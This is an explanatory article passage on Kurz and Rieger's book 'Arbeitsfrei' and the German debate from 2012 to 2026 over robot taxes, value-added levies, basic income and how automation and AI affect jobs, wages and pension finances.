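They believe the outcome depends on a society's own choices, and they devote the end of the book to how it can create the conditions for a fair replacement of people by machines. They want people to run the race with the machines rather than against them. Rieger had already proposed one such condition, the automation dividend, in 2012.

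The dividend would replace lost income, but workers whose pensions come from a tax on machines may still spend their days loading a machine. A basic income might help them indirectly, because people who can afford to leave a dull job are better placed to demand a less dull one. But it would not by itself preserve a miller's or printer's skill, or give workers a say in how a company arranges production around its machines.

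### How reviewers and critics responded

Hans Hütt reviewed the book in the taz on 21 December 2013. The headline, "Im Maschinenraum", echoed the name of Kurz's column in the FAZ, and the introductory line credited Kurz and Rieger with "the futurist manifesto of the 21st century". This is high praise but a slightly odd comparison, because Kurz and Rieger worry from the first pages about the people machines might harm. The Italian Futurists, who published their manifesto in 1909, adored speed and machines and showed little concern for such people.

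In May 2014 the novelist Ilija Trojanow wrote in the taz that machines were humanity's great opportunity, as long as they did not belong to individuals. This goes further than Rieger's tax. Trojanow sounded gloomier a year later, when he warned in another taz commentary that shareholders were profiting from automation while workers lost out, and that social conflict could follow.

Aaron Benanav, an American scholar of work and unemployment, later raised a more basic objection to the whole genre. His *Automatisierung und die Zukunft der Arbeit* disputes that automation must lead to a world in which machines do everything. According to the review *Die Angst vorm Automaten*, he thinks writers on the subject treat a vague idea of automation as the general cause of rising unemployment, and so conclude too quickly that human beings are superfluous.

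*Arbeitsfrei* is less vague than most such books. It follows grain through an automatic mill, so it can describe what each machine does and how many people still work there. Its claims about the wider economy are less well supported, because a visit to a mill can't establish whether the people who used to work there, or their children, found jobs elsewhere.

### Driverless cars and mental work since 2013

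A month before *Arbeitsfrei* appeared, two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, published a desk study of the same subject. They assessed about 700 occupations and concluded that machines could take over nearly half of all American jobs within twenty years. The New York Review of Books lists taxi drivers, receptionists, paralegals and loan officers among the most vulnerable, and puts the risk for programmers at about 50 per cent. Part two of Kurz and Rieger's book also opens with a chapter on driving and ends with one on office work.

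The jobs did not disappear on anything like that scale over the following decade. *Das knappe Gut Arbeit*, a German book on the scarcity of labour, uses long-distance lorry drivers and administrative staff as its main examples of failed forecasts. It cites an international comparison which found that employment had grown by 6 per cent in occupations rated at high risk ten years earlier. It adds that similar warnings had accompanied the robot in the 1970s and the computer in the 1990s.

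Such figures are evidence against the timetable more than against the technology. Driverless lorries can't replace many drivers while hardly any are on the road, so employment in that period is little guide to what happens once they are common. Driverless cars, however, are already in use. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has carried passengers without a driver in Phoenix since 2020 and has expanded to other American cities.

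The automation of mental work has advanced even faster. Kurz and Rieger discussed it last and called it a challenge that might even put our humanity in question. They expected machine intelligence to arrive in many small pieces, each "dumber" than a human brain but far faster and more efficient. Since late 2022, however, offices have been using general-purpose chatbots, in which a single system drafts letters, summarises files and writes program code.

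The two factors in the 2013 introduction, the speed of the change and the number of workers affected, help to explain why office workers may now have more reason to worry than drivers. A driverless taxi company has to build or buy every car and get permission in each city, while a software company can offer a new program to every office with an internet connection on the same day. Office work also employs far more people than driving does.

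## The dispute over taxing machines, 2012 to 2026

Direct replies to Rieger's essay are hard to trace. BIEN and the science almanac spread his argument without disputing it. Economists may have answered him in the FAZ's business pages, and he may have replied, but later writers on the subject did not build on any such exchange. Florian Butollo, a Berlin labour researcher, does not mention Rieger in *Automatisierungsdividende und gesellschaftliche Teilhabe*, despite its title. The best-documented objections to a machine tax come from economists responding to Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates five years after Rieger's essay.

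Part of the reason is that Rieger was early. For *Die Zukunft der Arbeit als öffentliches Thema*, Arlt, Kempe and Osterberg (2017) examined two years of coverage in eleven German newspapers and magazines. They write that the future of work was still a marginal subject in 2014 and a very prominent one in 2015. They also agree with two writers who remarked in 2012 that digital work had vanished from the public agenda.

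Politicians and lobby groups had been just as quiet. For *Towards an Automated (Anti-)Utopia* (2024), Philipp Frey (not the Oxford researcher Carl Benedikt Frey) went through publications of the federal government, the employers' confederation and the trade union federation. He found no significant discussion of automation for 2007 to 2011, probably because attention was on the financial crisis. The subject then returned as "Industrie 4.0", a programme for networked factories that its backers presented at the Hanover trade fair in 2011. Its founding report had 13 main authors, nine from companies and business associations and only one from the unions. The report called job losses unacceptable, partly because the fear of them could hold up the programme, and recommended retraining. Rieger had wanted to win over workers with the same fear by giving them a share of the money.

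His proposal also had a precursor. In the late 1970s and the 1980s, West German Social Democrats and trade unionists discussed a value-added levy, which opponents called a "machine tax", and the Austrian social affairs minister Alfred Dallinger campaigned for one. Industrial robots were entering factories at the time, and two oil crises had brought unemployment back. The historian Martina Heßler, writing in APuZ (2016), a periodical of Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, finds that the arguments about automation have hardly changed since the 1950s. One side predicts the end of work, sometimes with a call for a basic income, and the other replies that new jobs have always replaced the old ones. Although the end of work never came, Heßler thinks it is too simple to call the fears irrational, because people whose trade disappears lose something even if total employment grows.

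### Three ways to tax machines

"Robot tax" can mean different taxes. The simplest charges a company for each robot, perhaps about as much as the replaced workers used to pay in tax. A value-added levy, as in the example of the company with 100 workers, taxes wages, profits and interest together, regardless of how many machines the company uses. The third option is to raise existing taxes on profits, dividends and capital gains, on the theory that the gains from automation end up as these kinds of income.

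| | What it taxes | Who probably bears it | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge per robot | Each machine that meets a legal definition | Industries with many robots, and their customers | Use software or machines outside the definition; produce abroad |
| Value-added levy | Wages, profits and interest together | Profitable companies with few employees, their customers and partly their workers | Shift profits abroad; buy services from foreign suppliers |
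| Higher taxes on capital income | Profits, dividends and capital gains | Shareholders and business owners; partly workers, if investment falls | Move profits or one's residence abroad; put off selling shares |

In Germany, a charge per robot would mostly be a tax on making cars. Jens Südekum reports in *Digitalisierung und die Zukunft der Arbeit* (2018), a policy paper for the Institute of Labor Economics in Bonn, that carmakers and their direct suppliers added by far the most robots per worker between 1994 and 2014. An insurer whose customers enter their details online and whose software suggests a policy would owe nothing. Butollo uses insurers as an example of software replacing clerks without robots.

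A value-added levy would apply to the insurer, but not to whatever a company buys from others, and AI widens this gap. Suppose a German law firm dismisses five assistants who cost it 250,000 euros a year and subscribes to an American AI service instead. If the subscription costs 50,000 euros, the firm keeps the other 200,000 as profit, which is still subject to the levy. If the provider can charge 240,000 euros, the firm keeps only 10,000 and the rest leaves the German tax base.

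An ordinary sales tax, such as value-added tax, would close much of this gap, because it falls on what people in Germany buy, wherever the work was done. Rieger's "indirect" tax may have been of this kind. But many who pay it are pensioners, who would then be funding part of their own pensions.

Taxes on capital income would fall on fewer and richer people. According to OECD figures cited by Südekum, the richest tenth of households own almost 60 per cent of capital and company shares in Germany and about 80 per cent in the United States.

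### What industrial robots did to German jobs

Economists most often object that machines do not reduce paid work overall and therefore do not threaten the pension insurance. The main German evidence comes from a study by Südekum himself, Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen and Nicole Wößner, published as a discussion paper in 2017 and in the Journal of the European Economic Association in 2021. They compared how German jobs and wages developed between 1994 and 2014 where robots spread faster and where they spread more slowly. Their data on robot installations came from an industry federation whose surveys of manufacturers cover more than 90 per cent of the world market.

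Germany was a good place to study industrial robots. It had about two per thousand workers in 1994, roughly four times the US rate. By 2014, the German rate had nearly quadrupled.

Each additional robot reduced manufacturing employment by slightly more than two jobs. Companies installed 131,000 robots in those twenty years, which adds up to a loss of about 275,000 full-time jobs, or 23 per cent of the decline in industrial employment. New jobs outside manufacturing, mostly in services for businesses, made up for the whole loss. Workers in industries with many robots were no more likely than others to lose their jobs. Companies retrained some of them for maintenance or sales, and hired fewer young people.

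The robots did change wages. University graduates earned more, especially in research and management, and the researchers could measure no effect on the least qualified. But people with a completed apprenticeship, who make up almost three quarters of all employees, had moderate losses. Südekum suspects that unions and works councils accepted lower pay in return for secure jobs.

These numbers also allow a rough estimate of what a charge per robot could have raised. If the state had billed companies for the pension contributions on all 275,000 jobs, at an average wage of 40,000 euros and the 2012 rate of 19.6 per cent, it would have collected about 2.2 billion euros a year. That is 1.1 per cent of the contributions that the pension insurance received in 2012, enough to cut the contribution rate by about 0.2 percentage points. Two decades of robots in one of the world's most automated countries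 therefore had little effect on pension finances, even without counting the new jobs in services.

### Whether total wages will fall

Südekum also expects people to remain in work. He argues that machines lower costs and competition forces companies to lower their prices. Customers then buy more, so companies need workers again, as planters did after the cotton gin. His example is Amazon, which increased its warehouse robots from 1,400 to 45,000 between 2014 and 2017 and tripled its staff. The example is weaker than it looks, because some of Amazon's new customers used to buy from shops, which then needed fewer people.

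Südekum expects that if machines do reduce the demand for labour, wages will fall until companies want to hire people again. He therefore predicts lower pay in the middle of the wage scale, not mass unemployment.

This is reassuring about jobs, but much less so about pensions. Pension insurance loses as much revenue when everyone's pay falls by 10 per cent as when a tenth of jobs, at average pay, disappear. Südekum comes close to acknowledging this when he points out that much of Germany's redistribution runs through social insurance, which depends on wages. He expects this system to come under growing pressure as wages fall as a share of national income. In the robot study, productivity and profits rose but average wages did not. Südekum shares much of Rieger's concern about where the money will come from, although he thinks a robot tax is the wrong answer.

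Butollo adds that the new jobs are often worse than the old ones. Logistics employed 2.85 million people when he was writing, more than three times as many as the car industry, and about half did relatively unskilled and poorly paid work. If a car worker's job disappears and a warehouse job takes its place, the employment figures stay the same but pension contributions fall. Butollo blames this more on weak unions and political decisions than on technology. He wants higher pay in care, logistics and simple services, and shorter working hours without loss of pay. Both measures would support pension insurance through ordinary wages, with no new tax.

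Butollo distrusts the basic income, which was half of Rieger's plan. If the state guarantees everyone a minimum, he argues, companies can keep people on call and pay them very little. Südekum repeats the older complaint that a basic income fobs people off, and fears that the richest would pull further ahead. But a secure income also lets people refuse on-call work. The stronger effect would depend largely on the size of the payment, since people can't easily turn down work if their basic income doesn't cover the rent.

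Benanav argues against the automation writers on the basis of productivity. If machines were replacing people unusually fast, output per hour of work would also be growing unusually fast, but its growth has slowed. Benanav blames the shortage of jobs on slow economic growth. A defender of the levy can reply that a weak economy also hurts wage-based pensions, and that figures from before the spread of AI are weak evidence about its effects. But Rieger was counting on extra wealth from automation to share out, and Benanav's productivity figures show little sign of it for the years in which Rieger wrote.

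### Definitions and investment

Südekum doubts that a robot tax would work in practice. He asks what exactly a robot is, whether the tax should cover some technologies or all capital, how it would differ from the existing corporation tax on profits, and how countries would stop companies from moving away. A written statement to a Bundestag committee, which parliament had archived by July 2016, suggests considering a "robot quota", a limit on the share of robots in a company. Enforcing it would also require defining a robot. Inspectors would have to decide, for example, whether a production line with twelve arms is one robot or twelve, and how many employees it equals.

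A more workable idea in the same statement is to distribute profits to society if a company earns them with many robots and few employees. A tax office can measure profits and wages without counting machines. The difficulty of defining a robot is therefore a strong objection to a charge per robot, but hardly an objection to a value-added levy or a tax on capital income.

Südekum objects that a robot tax would hold back growth. He compares it to the Luddites' attacks on machines and says it keeps the cake small so that nobody gets too large a slice. ECONWATCH (2018) also rejects a machine tax in a policy brief, arguing that automation threatens the distribution of income, not the number of jobs. It recommends education and training instead.

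An ageing country has particular reason to worry about slower investment. Südekum cites a projection in which the German workforce shrinks from about 45 million to under 40 million by 2060. In Japan, where the outlook is worse, he finds little public fear of robots and a lot of work on machines for nursing and care. If Germany runs short of workers, a tax that discourages companies from buying machines would make the shortage worse.

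Rieger wanted automation to go faster, so the comparison with the Luddites doesn't fit his intentions, but those intentions don't change how a tax would affect the cost of machines. A better reply is that contributions charged only on wages already distort decisions in favour of machines. A levy that replaced part of them would reduce that advantage without raising the total burden on companies.

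Südekum also mentions a theoretical case for a robot tax in a footnote. The economist Uwe Thümmel built a model of a society that wants a certain amount of redistribution. As technology raises the highest incomes, the people who earn them react more strongly to income tax, for instance by working less or declaring less, and income tax becomes a less efficient way to redistribute. Taxing robots, which cause the inequality in the model, can then be more efficient. But Thümmel leaves out the tax's effect on long-run growth, which is what Südekum worries about.

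### Owning the machines

Südekum would rather change who owns the machines. He imagines a small country in which one man, "Herr K", owns all the robots and companies and everyone else works for him. When robots take over more tasks, wages fall and Herr K gets richer. If every resident owned an equal share of the companies, wages would fall just as much, but dividends would more than make up for the loss.

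To move in this direction, he suggests that companies gradually pay part of their employees' wages in shares. The state would have to subsidise this, because people can already buy shares with their wages. He sees two difficulties. Employees who own shares only in their own company can lose their job and their savings in the same bankruptcy, so they should mostly hold a broad mix. The largest profits also arise in a few extremely productive companies, whose owners have little reason to sell.

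Another drawback of replacing Rieger's dividend with employee shares is that only employees receive them. Someone who lost a job to a machine would stop receiving shares, and someone who never found a job would have none. A tax applies even to the profits of companies whose owners won't sell, and the state can spend the proceeds on anyone. But a later government can abolish a tax, whereas shares are property.

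Philipp Frey looks for a middle way, proposing more public investment in automation, with the dividends going to the public, and shorter working hours as productivity rises. This is close to Rieger's aim of faster automation for everyone's benefit, but the public would receive its share as an investor and would bear any losses.

### Young workers and AI in 2026

Most of this argument took place before chatbots came into use in offices. Südekum expected AI to affect different occupations than robots had, especially in services, but to have much the same effects, putting pressure on wages without causing mass unemployment. He acknowledged that the pressure could become stronger.

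The evidence from 2026 partly supports him. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in the total number of employees.

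German companies had reacted to industrial robots in a similar way, keeping their existing staff and hiring fewer beginners. However, the robot study covers twenty years, while the change in France took less than four. Neither of the newer findings proves that AI is the cause, and some of the young people may have found work in other occupations.

If beginners did not find work, pension contributions would hardly fall at first. Beginners earn little, so the pension insurance would lose far less than if the same number of experienced workers were dismissed. The shortfall would grow later, when these people reached the age at which they would have earned most. A government that waits for contributions to fall before it designs a new levy could therefore react many years late.

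### From Bill Gates to the German pension reform

The robot tax became widely known in February 2017, when Gates supported it in an interview with the business magazine Quartz. According to MLP's summary, he argued that a human worker pays income tax and social contributions, so a company whose robot does the same work should pay a comparable charge. This is very close to what Rieger had written in the FAZ. But Gates was willing to see automation slow down, and the economists who answered him mostly criticised him for that. In the same month the European Parliament voted on rules for robots and declined to pursue a robot tax.

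The idea returned in Germany during the pension debate of August 2026 through two very different sources, Höfgen's column in the taz and the financial advice company MLP. MLP's complaint about the reformers suggests that they were not seriously considering an AI levy. MLP argues that Gates's proposal has become far more relevant since 2017, when people associated it with machines such as self-driving warehouse vehicles. MLP stands to gain if people doubt the public pension, but the pension does depend on wages, and MLP's criticism of this is based on fact.
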